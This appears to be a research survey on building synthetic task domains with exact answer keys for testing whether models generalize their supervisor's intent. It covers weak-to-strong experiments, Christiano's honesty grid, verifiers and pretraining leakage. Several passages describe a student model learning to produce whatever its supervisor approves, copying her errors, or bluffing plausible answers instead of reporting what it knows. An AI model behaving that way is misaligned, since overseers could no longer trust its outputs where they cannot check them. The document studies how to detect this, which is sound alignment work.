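# Synthetic task domains with computable ground truth for testing intent generalization

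## What is intent generalization, and why test it in an artificial domain?

A machine-learning model shows intent generalization when it keeps doing what its supervisor intended on inputs that the supervisor cannot judge correctly. This matters because people shape the behaviour of language models largely by judging their outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, human raters score a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one.

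Suppose a programmer trains a language model to write software to order. She can read a twenty-line program and tell whether it does what the customer asked for. She can only run and skim a million-line program, so she will approve some that are wrong and reject some that are right. She therefore trains the model on short programs, perhaps adding her unreliable judgments of a few long ones, and then uses it to write long ones. At least two rules fit everything she taught it. One is to write the program the customer asked for, and the other is to write a program she will approve. Both rules produce the same code when the program is twenty lines long, but they can produce different code when it is a million. She can't tell which rule the model learned from whether she approves its programs, because a model that follows the second rule will get her approval too.

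The programmer here is a *weak supervisor*, meaning any person, program or smaller model whose labels train another model but are wrong or missing on hard inputs. The model being trained is the *student*, and it may well be the better programmer. The *intended behaviour* is to write the program that the customer's request calls for. If the student still does this when the program takes a million lines, intent has generalized. A student could also fail because it lacks the skill to write long programs, so a good test has to distinguish that from a failure of intent to generalize.

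### The weak-to-strong experiment

Researchers worry most about humans supervising a model far more capable than they are. That case is awkward to study directly, since nobody could mark the answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the human's place. Both models in their experiment start out pretrained, meaning that they have learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The experimenters then fine-tune them, which is further training on a small set of examples of one task. The procedure has three steps:

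1. Fine-tune the small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels a fresh set of examples, mistakes included.
2. Fine-tune the large model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for everything the large model could do on the task.

All three models sit the same test, and the result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

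PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (strong ceiling − supervisor score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that reached the ceiling would have a PGR of 1, and one that did no better than its supervisor would have 0. The student trains without an answer key, but the experimenters need one to train the supervisor, train the ceiling model and mark the test.

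Training pushes the student to match the supervisor's labels, including the errors, so it is not obvious why the PGR should ever rise above zero. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, the student should end up imitating the supervisor perfectly. Their explanation is that the student already learned the relevant ability in pretraining, so the weak labels only have to indicate which ability to use. Getting a model to use an ability it already has is called elicitation. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on open models, offers a Bayesian version of this explanation, in which the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's crude heuristics than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth.

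In 2023, GPT-4 trained by a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap on natural-language classification tasks. Student models of that generation usually recovered only about a tenth on reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies human raters will prefer. Results on chess puzzles were mixed.

Reward modelling is the closest of these tasks to judging what a person wants, so its lower figure deserves more weight for intent generalization than the headline figure. Burns and colleagues list the difference between the two figures as an open question. But the positive result on language tasks seems robust, since EleutherAI found a PGR above zero on all 21 datasets with a gap to measure, using a student of 8 billion parameters and a supervisor of half a billion.

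Burns and colleagues name two weaknesses in their set-up that could make these results look better than they should. The first is *pretraining leakage*. The student's pretraining text contains many examples of humans doing these tasks competently. One of the datasets consists of simple science questions, for example, and Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that similar questions appear in GPT-4's pretraining data. A few poor labels may then be enough to elicit behavior the student has already seen many times. A model that surpassed humans at some task would have seen no examples of performance at that level. It would have worked out the ability for itself, and this latent ability might be harder to elicit.

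They report one small test without the leak, in computer vision. The student was pretrained on images alone, without classification labels, yet it did significantly better than AlexNet, the older image classifier that supervised it. So leakage is probably not the full explanation, although classifying photographs is quite different from following an instruction.

*Imitation saliency* is how easily the student can copy its supervisor. A small language model makes peculiar mistakes, and a large model's pretraining does not prepare it to predict them. Consistent with this, students copied some of their supervisors' errors, but larger students agreed with those errors less often than smaller ones did, even though training pushed both to agree. By contrast, a model that has read a great deal of human writing will be good at predicting what a human would say, including where the human is wrong.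 In the programmer's case, such a model would be very good at predicting what reviewers let through. "Say what the supervisor would say" would then be an easy rule to learn, and experiments with today's pairs of models may hardly test for it. Initial experiments by Burns and colleagues with different kinds of supervisor error also suggest that students generalize better when the errors are hard to imitate, so the choice of supervisor matters considerably in any such experiment.

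### Christiano's grid

An earlier proposal approaches the problem without a second model. Christiano (2021), in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, asked whether a model that learns to answer honestly where humans can check will also answer honestly where they cannot. His example is a language model that has read plenty of English and French but has no large set of translations to learn from. English speakers want to ask it about French sentences. Suppose they can check its answers about grammar with a textbook and its answers about the meanings of words with a dictionary, but have no way to check what it reports about tone, such as whether a writer sounds angry or sad. The training then fills in a grid with one cell left over:

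| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the information to predict text | trained | trained | trained |
| Gives plausible answers about it | trained | trained | trained |
| Gives accurate answers about it | trained | trained | not trained |

The experiment tests what happens in the last cell. In a real emergency nobody could check the answers about tone, but here the experimenters can hold back bilingual speakers and have them mark those answers at the end. Christiano adds that comparing tone with grammar would mislead, since one may be harder than the other. It is better to compare, within one category, a model that was supervised there with a model that was not, using the supervised model as the strong ceiling.

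The grid adds to the weak-to-strong set-up by separating knowing from reporting. The top row represents knowing, in the deliberately thin sense that the model must contain information about tone because it uses tone to predict which words come next. The bottom row represents reporting. If the model predicts French text well but still answers wrongly about tone, it has failed to report what it knows. The programmer needed this distinction to tell a student that cannot write long programs from one that can but writes something else.

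The number of columns is deliberately small. Machine learning usually generalizes best from a great variety of similar examples, so a thousand columns would make the last one easy. Christiano prefers three to five because he thinks the real problem has few steps: questions humans answer quickly, questions they answer with careful thought, questions where only a very thorough analysis catches the mistakes, and questions they never get right. A model would have to make the jump to the last group after seeing only two or three earlier jumps.

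The middle row is there because he doubted that accuracy training in two categories would carry over to the third by itself. People who know no French can still penalize a reply that doesn't address the question. They can also ask about the same construction in several contexts and compare the replies. A model that passes these checks is either honest or very good at bluffing, and honesty might be easier to learn.

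His biggest concern about the design is a form of pretraining leakage, which he described two years before the term appeared in the OpenAI paper. Honest answers to questions about French sentences closely resemble what people have already written, for instance in textbooks and on language forums, while convincing nonsense about French sentences is much rarer. Pretraining has therefore already biased the model towards the honest rule, and that bias would disappear on subjects that no human understands. To avoid this, he suggests using a model that plays the video game StarCraft and explains the state of play in English. He also describes a version with the board game Go, with questions such as "is this group of stones alive or dead?" In both cases the model would know the game only from playing it, and would have read no human commentary that it could repeat.

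In his comments on the post, collected in *All of Jonathan Uesato's Comments + Replies*, Uesato asked what a failure would prove. Some people are optimistic about generalization and expect a model trained on easy decisions to get the hard ones right too. Others are optimistic about scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help people judge hard cases, for example by laying out the arguments on both sides or splitting a question into parts that a person can check. If that kind of oversight works, few questions remain that humans can never get right. A model's failure on French tone would therefore count against the first view but not the second.

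Christiano accepted this reading but disagreed that the two hopes are independent. He expected oversight to be insufficient in some cases, and the approach he thought realistic would use whatever reports do generalize to help supervise everything else. Under that approach, a negative result would also weaken oversight somewhat by removing one of its inputs.

They also disagreed about the odds. Uesato put the chance of a negative result above 80%, while Christiano guessed there was around a 50% chance of a strong positive one. Much of the difference concerned the plausibility row. Uesato thought that training for plausible answers produces plausible answers, which could be completely honest or inaccurate to any degree short of incoherence. Christiano replied that staying coherent under determined questioning requires a real grasp of what the words mean to people, so there are far fewer ways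 to pass than it seems. The disagreement is empirical, so argument alone could not settle it.

### What an artificial domain offers

Another commenter doubted that the French experiment could settle it either, because success in each cell of the grid is a matter of degree and a language model's grasp of tone is imperfect. Suppose a model trained for accuracy on tone gives coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time, and a model trained only for plausibility does so 17% of the time. The second model's extra errors might come from a failure to report what it knows. They could just as well arise because accuracy training taught the first model something new about tone, or about what humans mean by the word. Christiano said he would tentatively count such a result as negative, but the error rates alone do not distinguish between these explanations.

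One solution is to replace French with something the experimenter has made. A comment under the same post sketches a version that uses graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with links (edges) between some of them. Wang, Westover and Zhao ran a similar experiment in a student project, *Off-Distribution Generalization of Transformers for Shortest Paths*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to give the length of the shortest path from vertex 1 to vertex 2 in random graphs of 3 to 15 vertices. They then fine-tuned it to give the distance from vertex 1 to any vertex along that path, but only in graphs of up to 7 vertices, so the larger graphs were the unsupervised cell. A model that can find the length of the whole path has plausibly worked out the distances along it, so the experiment tests whether the model will report those distances in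 the larger graphs.

It mostly did. On larger graphs, the mean squared error for vertices along the path was about 0.15, a typical miss of less than half an edge. For vertices anywhere in the graph, the error rose to between 47 and 73, a typical miss of seven to nine edges. The experiment is modest: it uses correct labels on the easy cases, gives no verbal instruction that could be misread, and omits the plausibility training, but it does show the benefit of moving to an artificial domain.

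One advantage of an artificial domain is an exact answer key. A short, standard algorithm gives the true distance in any graph, however large, so hard cases take no more effort to mark than easy ones and need no bilingual judge. EleutherAI ends its replication by saying that even when a model happens to generalize as its trainers hoped, somebody has to verify this against a signal more reliable than unaided human supervision. A generated domain has that signal from the start, and the experimenter can withhold it from the student or corrupt it by any chosen amount.

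The other benefit is control over what the student has seen. Wang and colleagues trained their transformer from scratch, using only graphs they had generated, of which there are far too many for a network of its size to memorize. They could therefore list everything the model had reason to learn. When it failed on vertices away from the path, they could attribute the failure to its training, which had never required those distances. Later sections discuss how to get similar control over a student already trained on much of the internet.

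## What makes intended behaviour computable, and how is a student scored against it?

A program could mark every answer in the shortest-path experiment because each question had one exact meaning. In a test of intent generalization, a program must likewise be able to work out what the designer meant by every instruction the student might receive, or at least check whether a given output is what she meant.

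### The parts of a domain

Researchers who train models to reason have already built most of the machinery. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, created 400 environments that each produce an unlimited supply of problems and mark the answers, so that a model can learn from them by trial and error. They define an environment as three parts:

E = (I, P, R)

I is an input template, a text with blanks. In the sorting environment, the template is an instruction to put numbers in ascending order, with a blank for the numbers. P is the problem generator, a program that samples content for the blanks. R is the verifier, a program that takes the model's output and returns a reward, which is always between −1 and 1 in this suite. Each environment also has a difficulty level d, a whole number from 0 upwards, which changes what the generator samples. Sorting problems contain roughly 3 × 1.1^d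 numbers, so level 0 gives lists of three and level 20 gives lists of about twenty.

Some verifiers compute the right answer and compare it with the model's. The sorting verifier, for example, sorts the list, which the model has to do without running code. Others check the model's answer without computing their own. A Sudoku puzzle may have several solutions, so the verifier tests whether the completed grid obeys the rules. The generator makes the puzzle by blanking out cells in a full grid. For integration problems, the generator builds a random function, differentiates it and asks for a function with that derivative. The verifier differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with the given derivative. Differentiation is mechanical, but even specialist software sometimes fails to integrate a function. A designer can therefore mark answers she could not have found herself, which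 helps when a test covers cases that someone is unable to judge.

An intent test needs two more parts. The first is an *instruction language*, which is a set of instructions with exact semantics, a rule that fixes the intended output of each instruction on each input. The sorting environment gives the same instruction in every problem and changes only the numbers, so testing whether a model follows instructions requires a larger set. The second part is a *supervisor with a stated limit*, whose labels fail at a known point. Zeng and colleagues did not need a weak supervisor because their verifier supplies the reward throughout training. In an intent test, the experimenter keeps the verifier out of training and uses it only to score the student.

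The classic river crossing puzzle shows what exact semantics involve. Several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be in the presence of another actor's agent unless his own agent is there too. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) turns this rule into a condition that a program can test. A bank is unsafe if an actor is there without his own agent while another actor's agent is present, and both banks must be safe after every crossing. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), an Apple study that uses the same puzzle, also applies the rule inside the boat.

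The versions with and without the boat rule allow exactly the same crossings. Suppose actor 1 shares the boat with agent 2, and agent 1 is not with them. If agent 1 stayed behind, the far bank becomes unsafe when the boat lands. If agent 1 had already crossed, the near bank was unsafe before the boat left. The version without the boat rule therefore forbids the trip anyway. Such an equivalence would be hard to prove for two wordings of an instruction in ordinary English.

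The difficulty setting also needs care, because a bigger problem is not always harder. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave river-crossing puzzles to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, and did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Zeng and colleagues guard against this by requiring that any model that can solve the harder problems in an environment can also solve the easier ones. For example, a model that can sort eleven numbers can sort ten by adding a number smaller than all the others, sorting the list and removing that number.

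An intent test should also vary the supervisor's limit separately from the difficulty for the student. If the supervisor starts making mistakes exactly where the lists get long, a student's poor results on long lists could be due to either the supervisor's mistakes or the length. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of over 100 generators, has separate settings for difficulty (such as the number of vertices in a graph), structure (such as the depth of a proof) and presentation (such as variable names). With separate settings like these, an experimenter can move the point at which the supervisor fails without changing the student's task.

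### A language with three words

Here is a complete domain that is small enough to check by hand. The input is a list of digits and the instruction is a string of invented words:

- "wug" moves the first item to the end.
- "dax" reverses the list.
- "lof" drops the last item.

The words apply from left to right, and an empty list stays empty. The designer has to settle that last detail, because otherwise "lof lof lof" would have no defined result on a list of two. On the list 3 1 4 2, the instruction "wug dax lof" works like this:

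1. "wug" gives 1 4 2 3.
2. "dax" gives 3 2 4 1.
3. "lof" gives 3 2 4.

The intended output is 3 2 4. A supervisor who always stops after two words is right about every instruction of one or two words, but here she would answer 3 2 4 1.

A *distinguishing input* is one on which the intended rule and a rival rule give different outputs. Most three-word instructions distinguish "obey every word" from "obey the first two words", but some do not. When the instruction "lof wug dax" is applied to the list 7 4, the first word leaves only the 7, and the other two words, which move or reverse items, cannot change a one-item list. Both rules give 7, so a student's answer of 7 doesn't show which rule it follows. A program can find the distinguishing inputs by running both rules and comparing the results.

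The rest of the domain takes a few lines of code. The generator picks a random list and random words, the verifier applies the words to the list and compares the result with the student's answer, and the difficulty is the number of words in the instruction. A vocabulary of three words allows only 27 three-word instructions, so a real experiment would benefit from a larger one. Ten words would allow 1,000.

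### Counting three kinds of answer

Suppose an experimenter trains two copies of one model on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included, using a different training method for each. She then gives both students 1,000 three-word tests, of which 900 are distinguishing, and gets these results:

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing tests: intended answer | 540 | 540 |
| Distinguishing tests: supervisor's answer | 270 | 0 |
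| Distinguishing tests: any other answer | 90 | 360 |
| Remaining 100 tests: correct | 100 | 100 |
| Score | 64% | 64% |

The supervisor is right only on the 100 tests where the third word makes no difference, so she scores 10%. The strong ceiling, from a third copy of the model, is 95%. The PGR is the same for both students:

PGR = (64 − 10) / (95 − 10) = 54/85 ≈ 0.64

But they fail in different ways. In three quarters of its errors, student A gives the supervisor's answer, so it has apparently learned to stop where she stops, at least some of the time. Student B never gives her answer. It seems to attempt all three words but get them wrong. In the programmer example, A sometimes writes whatever the programmer would approve, while B isn't yet good enough at long programs. More practice at carrying out instructions should help B, but could just make A better at predicting the supervisor's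 answer. The PGR doesn't distinguish these failures because it depends only on the number of correct answers.

A student could stop a word early without having learned that mistake from the supervisor, so the three-way count alone doesn't show imitation. The ceiling model provides a comparison because it never saw the supervisor's labels. If only a handful of its 50 errors were early stops, ordinary slips cannot explain A's 270. The ceiling model was also a copy of the same model as B and reached 95%, so B was capable of learning the skill, but its training neither taught nor elicited it.

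Burns and colleagues measured copying separately from accuracy, as the share of test inputs on which the student and the supervisor give the same answer. In the example, A agrees with the supervisor on 370 tests and B on 100. The supervisor is right on only 100, so A must be copying some of her mistakes. Burns and colleagues reasoned the same way about their own students, whose rate of agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

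However, all 22 language datasets had been converted into questions with two possible answers, so when the supervisor is wrong, the student can only be right or give the supervisor's answer. A student that guessed at random would appear to copy half of the supervisor's mistakes.

This makes one of their best results harder to interpret. They changed the training to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when those contradict the labels. For the largest student with the smallest supervisor, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the students agreed with fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But when a question has only two possible answers, a student that disagrees with a mistake is automatically right, so the lower agreement isn't separate evidence that the students stopped copying rather than improved at the task. In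 the word-list domain, a list has many possible values, so a student can avoid the supervisor's mistake and still be wrong, which allows copying and accuracy to be measured separately.

Rewards designed for training can also make it harder to distinguish intended answers from unintended ones. The sorting verifier in *RLVE* gives a reward of (x/N)^10 when x of the N numbers are in the right place, so nine out of ten earns about 0.35. This partial credit helps a model learn before it can solve whole problems. In the word-list domain, though, a mark for each correct position could give the supervisor's 3 2 4 1 nearly full credit, because its first three items match the intended 3 2 4. An intent test should record the answer itself and classify it afterwards.

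Formatting mistakes also need their own count. A strict verifier that expects only spaces between numbers will mark "3, 2, 4" wrong even if the student obeyed the instruction. An experimenter who counted such answers under "any other answer" would mistake a formatting habit for a lack of ability. Stojanovski and colleagues reward correct formatting during their transfer experiments but exclude it from the accuracy they report.

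The experimenter also has to avoid using the correct labels to make decisions about training. Burns and colleagues found that when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student often improved for a while and then got worse as it picked up the supervisor's errors. Using the correct labels to choose when to stop training raised the PGR on language tasks by 15 percentage points compared with the end of training. They call this cheating, since a real supervisor would not have those labels. This mistake is easy to make in a generated domain, where the correct labels are always available.

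### Training data that fit two rules

The experimenter could also train the student only on instructions of one or two words. "Obey every word" and "obey the first two words" would then fit the training data equally well.

This design comes from linguistics. Children learning English hear plenty of questions like "Has the cat gone?", which could be formed by moving the first auxiliary verb, the last one, or the one in the main clause to the front of the sentence. Children always settle on the main-clause rule, and never produce questions like "Has the man who seen the cat is going?" Chomsky concluded that people must have an innate preference for rules about structure, since what children hear does not favour such rules. This argument is called the *poverty of the stimulus*, though other linguists dispute how poor the stimulus is.

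Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, turned the argument into a test of BERT, an early pretrained language model. They credit the experimental design to Wilson (2006). They fine-tuned BERT to classify questions as acceptable or unacceptable. One acceptable training question was "Has the man who is going seen the cat?" It comes from the statement "The man who is going has seen the cat", where "has" is both the main-clause auxiliary and the last one. The same was true of every training example, so BERT could get them all right with either rule.

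The test questions came from statements like "The man has seen the cat who is going". Here the main-clause auxiliary is "has" but the last auxiliary is "is", so the two rules produce different questions. A model that learned the main-clause rule accepts "Has the man seen the cat who is going?", while one that learned the last-auxiliary rule accepts "Is the man has seen the cat who going?" BERT nearly always followed the main-clause rule on these questions.

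The same logic applies directly to the word-list domain, with three-word instructions as the test, but the two rules have a different significance. Warstadt and Bowman wanted to know which rule a learner prefers, and neither rule belonged to a supervisor. In an intent test, the supervisor meant one of the rules, and her labels happen to fit the other as well.

Passing such a test rules out one rival, but others may remain. For example, a student that obeys at most three words gives the intended answer on all 1,000 tests and would do so on a million more of the same kind. But given "wug dax lof dax" and the input 3 1 4 2, it stops after the third word and outputs 3 2 4 instead of the intended 4 2 3. Four-word tests catch this student but miss one that obeys at most four words. Warstadt and Bowman call it a fundamental limitation of the design that it cannot establish that a model has adopted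 any particular rule, because some other rule could always make the same predictions.

They met the problem in one of their own experiments, on the word "any". In sentences like theirs, "any" needs a negation in the right structural position. The rival rule they had prepared was that the negation only has to come before "any". All 20 of their fine-tuned copies of BERT learned the training examples perfectly, but six then classified the test sentences consistently by some other rule. These six seemed to be grouping together the sentences with "any" near the end, but this is uncertain because the same sentences also had "any" in the main clause. In the three-way count, answers like these would go under "any other answer" and look like a lack of ability, so an experimenter should check that category for patterns. For example, a student that consistently obeyed only the last two words of "wug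 dax lof" would answer 2 4 1, which is neither the intended answer nor the supervisor's.

Warstadt and Bowman argue that an unforeseen rule is unlikely to imitate the structural one across several unrelated tests. A model can classify a pair of test sentences in four ways, so they assume that such a rule has a one in four chance of imitating the structural one in each experiment. The probability of this happening in at least three experiments out of four is 13/256, or about 5%. The calculation treats the four experiments as independent, and the one in four chance is a guess. It also doesn't exclude a rule like "obey at most three words", which agrees with the intended rule in every experiment that stops at three words.

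Extending the tests towards where the limit might be, with more words, longer lists and unfamiliar combinations, protects better against such rival rules. The conclusion must still be bounded, for example that the student kept obeying every word as the instructions grew from two words to eight. In practice that may be enough, because a rule with a cut-off at nine words would need its own explanation, such as a limit on how many steps the model can carry out.

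### What "exact" does not guarantee

A verifier measures agreement with the designer's rule, and the designer could have chosen a different one. For example, the string "wug dax lof" doesn't itself specify left-to-right order. Someone used to mathematical notation, where f(g(x)) means applying g first, might start from the right and answer 1 3 4. *The Illusion of Thinking* reflects a similar choice, since its verifiers accept any legal solution to a puzzle. Verifiers that required the fewest moves would score the same answers differently.

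Two-word examples are enough to teach a student the order of the words, but not whether a third word counts. If a student has seen only labelled examples with one or two words, without any explanation, and it stops after two words, it has guessed a different rule from the designer's. It hasn't ignored anyone's wishes in the ordinary sense, because it had no way of knowing them. The programmer's customer, by contrast, wants a particular program whether or not anybody labels it correctly, and the model can learn what he wants from his request. A designer who wants to test intent should therefore give the student some other evidence of the intended rule, such as an English sentence stating that every word applies. Without this, the experiment measures which rule the model tends to learn by default, which is what Warstadt and Bowman wanted to know but only part of what an intent test is for.

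In mathematics, too, a formal statement can differ from what someone meant by it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, marks proofs for a collection of 68 problems using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A proof that passes establishes the statement written in Lean, but that statement may not be the conjecture the mathematician intended. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the problems into Lean, and Epoch AI used an AI system to translate the other 18. Epoch AI warns that there may be errors because its staff are not Lean experts.

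Generators can contain mistakes that even a perfect verifier will not catch. In their river-crossing experiments, Apple's researchers kept the boat at three seats while raising the number of pairs above five. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues point out that these puzzles have no solution. A boat with two seats can take at most three pairs across, and a boat with three seats can take at most five. With four seats, any number of pairs can cross. The verifier was correct to reject every answer to the unsolvable puzzles, but the resulting zeros do not measure the models' ability.

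The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* restricts the analysis to fewer than six pairs, arguing that larger puzzles need a boat for four and become a different kind of problem. It maintains that the main finding survives because most models already failed at three pairs, where eleven crossings are enough. The mistake doesn't affect the three-pair results, since three pairs can cross in a boat for two, but the original scores for six or more pairs should not count as evidence.

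A designer can avoid unsolvable problems by building each one around a known solution. In one *RLVE* environment, the task is to find a route through a graph that visits every vertex exactly once. The generator first creates such a route and then adds other edges, so an answer always exists. The verifier must accept any valid route, not just the original, because the added edges may create others.

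Hand-written problems can contain errors far more often. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point and an incorrect one earns none. Epoch AI planned early on to strengthen its quality control with more expert review, better peer review and larger bounties for finding errors.

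Even so, automatic marking made FrontierMath scores look precise while many of the problems contained errors. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of problems: Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed another 12, leaving 338.

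Errors in a hand-written key could be especially misleading in an intent test. The people who write the key for hard cases may have the same blind spots as the people who supervise the student. If both make the same mistake, the student will gain marks for copying it. This is much less likely when a program applies the same rule to easy and hard cases.

Generated domains also need less checking. Each FrontierMath problem needed a separate check by someone who could solve it. The word-list verifier is one short program, which a person can read in full and test on a few examples. But a single bug in it can spoil thousands of tests, and a bug that appears only beyond the supervisor's limit is easy to miss. Suppose the verifier mistakenly reads only the first three words of every instruction. It would pass any check that used three words or fewer. On four-word tests, it would give full marks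 to the student that obeys at most three words and fail the student that obeys all four. To catch this, the designer would have to work through some long instructions by hand or compare the results with those of a second verifier, written independently.

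## How can the answers be kept out of what the model already knows?

A correct verifier doesn't help if the student learned the answers in pretraining. A student that already knows what "wug dax lof" does can give the intended output even if its supervisor's labels taught it nothing, and the experimenter will wrongly credit the supervision. A *latent answer* is an answer, or a rule that yields it, that the student already knows from pretraining.

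In the word-list domain, four different things could be latent:

- **The exact problem.** The student may have read that "wug dax lof" turns 3 1 4 2 into 3 2 4.
- **The rule.** It may never have seen this list, but know that "dax" means "reverse".
- **The kind of behaviour.** It may not know any of the words, but have learned from ordinary language that every word of an instruction counts.
- **The general skills.** It may only know how to reverse a list and read English.

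Each of the common precautions removes some of these and leaves others:

| | Exact problem | Rule | Kind of behaviour | General skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freshly sampled problems | removed, if there are enough possible problems | stays | stays | stays |
| Renamed symbols | stays, under new names | stays | stays | stays |
| Altered rules | removed where the old and new answers differ | old rule stays, as a rival | stays | stays |
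| Rules drawn at random after the training cutoff | removed | removed, though its parts may be familiar | stays | stays |
| Student trained from scratch on generated data | removed | removed | removed | removed |

### Fresh problems, new names and altered twins

Stojanovski and colleagues argue that generating problems afresh eliminates concerns about memorization because no two are identical. That depends on how many different problems the generator can produce. With a vocabulary of three words and lists of four digits, there are only 270,000 three-word problems, and a student could see most of them in training. A vocabulary of ten words and lists of ten digits give ten trillion. Even then, fresh sampling only prevents the student from having seen the exact problem. A student that has read how to solve Sudoku can still use the method on a new grid.

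Changing the names in a puzzle does less than one might expect to keep a model from relying on answers it already knows. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, using knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "Neither of us is a knave". If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false, so Bob would be a knight. But Bob's statement would also be false, which is impossible for a knight. So Ann is the knight and Bob is the knave. If Bob's statement is changed to "At least one of us is a knave", the same kind of reasoning shows that Ann is the knave and Bob is the knight.

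The second puzzle is a *perturbed twin* of the first. It needs the same method and is about as hard, but has a different answer, so a student that has only memorized the first puzzle will get it wrong. Xie and colleagues wrote a program that makes such twins by replacing a statement, or part of one, and solving the puzzle again. They then calculated a memorization score:

memorization score = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved together with their twins) / all puzzles

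If a student solves 900 out of 1,000 puzzles but only 400 of those together with their twins, its score is 0.5.

They fine-tuned two models, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles for each number of people. On training puzzles with eight people, the score reached about 50%. An unreliable reasoner would also solve some puzzles and fail their twins, but it wouldn't be expected to score that high. If it solves each puzzle with probability p, independently of the twin, its expected score is p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

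The scores were lower when only the puzzles' wording changed, for example when the people were given unusual names. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can solve the same puzzle in different words. But a model that has memorized a puzzle could also recognize it under new names and repeat the answer, which would still be right. A model may therefore recognize a renamed puzzle that a text search would miss.

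Memorization did not prevent the models from learning the method. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, with answers but no reasoning steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer had at least one person's role wrong. It could not have improved by memorizing those answers, although each could still contain some correct roles. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when Xie and colleagues trained it on similarly wrong answers to five-person puzzles. A high memorization score therefore doesn't show that a student lacks the method, so a designer also needs to test it on new problems.

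### Altered rules

An altered rule makes the familiar answer wrong. In ordinary arithmetic, 45 + 36 is 81. In base 9, where a column carries at nine, the same sum is 82. Not every sum distinguishes the two rules, since 12 + 34 is 46 in both.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested the models of the time on this and ten similar alterations in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. Asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. It had mostly understood the instruction, because when they asked it for the number after a given one in base 9, it was right 90% of the time. They also invented "ThonPy", a version of Python that counts the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of programs in Python and 24.8% in ThonPy. In chess, it judged whether an opening was legal with 87.8% accuracy. When the knights and bishops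 swapped starting squares, its accuracy fell to 53.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The pattern across bases also suggests that memory played a part. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rare. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, however, it reached 88.4% in base 9, so it already had much of the ability and was not only reciting. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist. They also admit that the altered tasks may be inherently harder, since base 11 has an extra digit to learn, and that some of the alterations probably appear in pretraining data.

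For an intent test, the main problem with altered rules is that the student has already learned the original ones. When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, their fine-tuned models solved almost none of the puzzles, perhaps because they still treated knights as honest. A student like this may fail because it learned the old rule so strongly, whatever its supervisor taught it. Experimenters should therefore count answers that follow the old rule separately and avoid supervisors whose own mistakes follow it. If the supervisor slips into base 10 on hard sums, an answer of 81 could mean that the student copied the supervisor or that it fell back on ordinary arithmetic.

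### Unfamiliar programming languages

More recent work uses programming languages that few people use. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python, but in five obscure languages no model solved more than 11.2%. Showing the models three solved examples barely helped.

One of the languages is Brainfuck, which has eight commands for moving along a row of memory cells and changing their contents. GitHub has about 2,000 projects labelled as Brainfuck and 685,000 labelled as Python. Besides being rare, these languages are awkward by design, which also made the task harder for the models. Most of the programs they wrote in Brainfuck ran but often gave the wrong output, while most of those in the rarest languages didn't run at all.

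*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), a follow-up three months later, showed that the models could do more than their low scores suggested. Sharma and Chopra had interpreted those scores as a real limit on what the models could do. In the follow-up, models could edit files, run programs any number of times and submit up to three answers to each problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, one of the models in the earlier study, averaged 99.7% across four of the languages. Its score in Whitespace, a language written entirely in spaces, tabs and line breaks, rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%.

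Both models often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck code instead of writing it themselves. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 solved only 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and Opus only 27. GPT-5.4's score was still 36%, far above the 6.2% it reached in the first study with up to five rounds of feedback, so the freedom to test and revise probably helped too.

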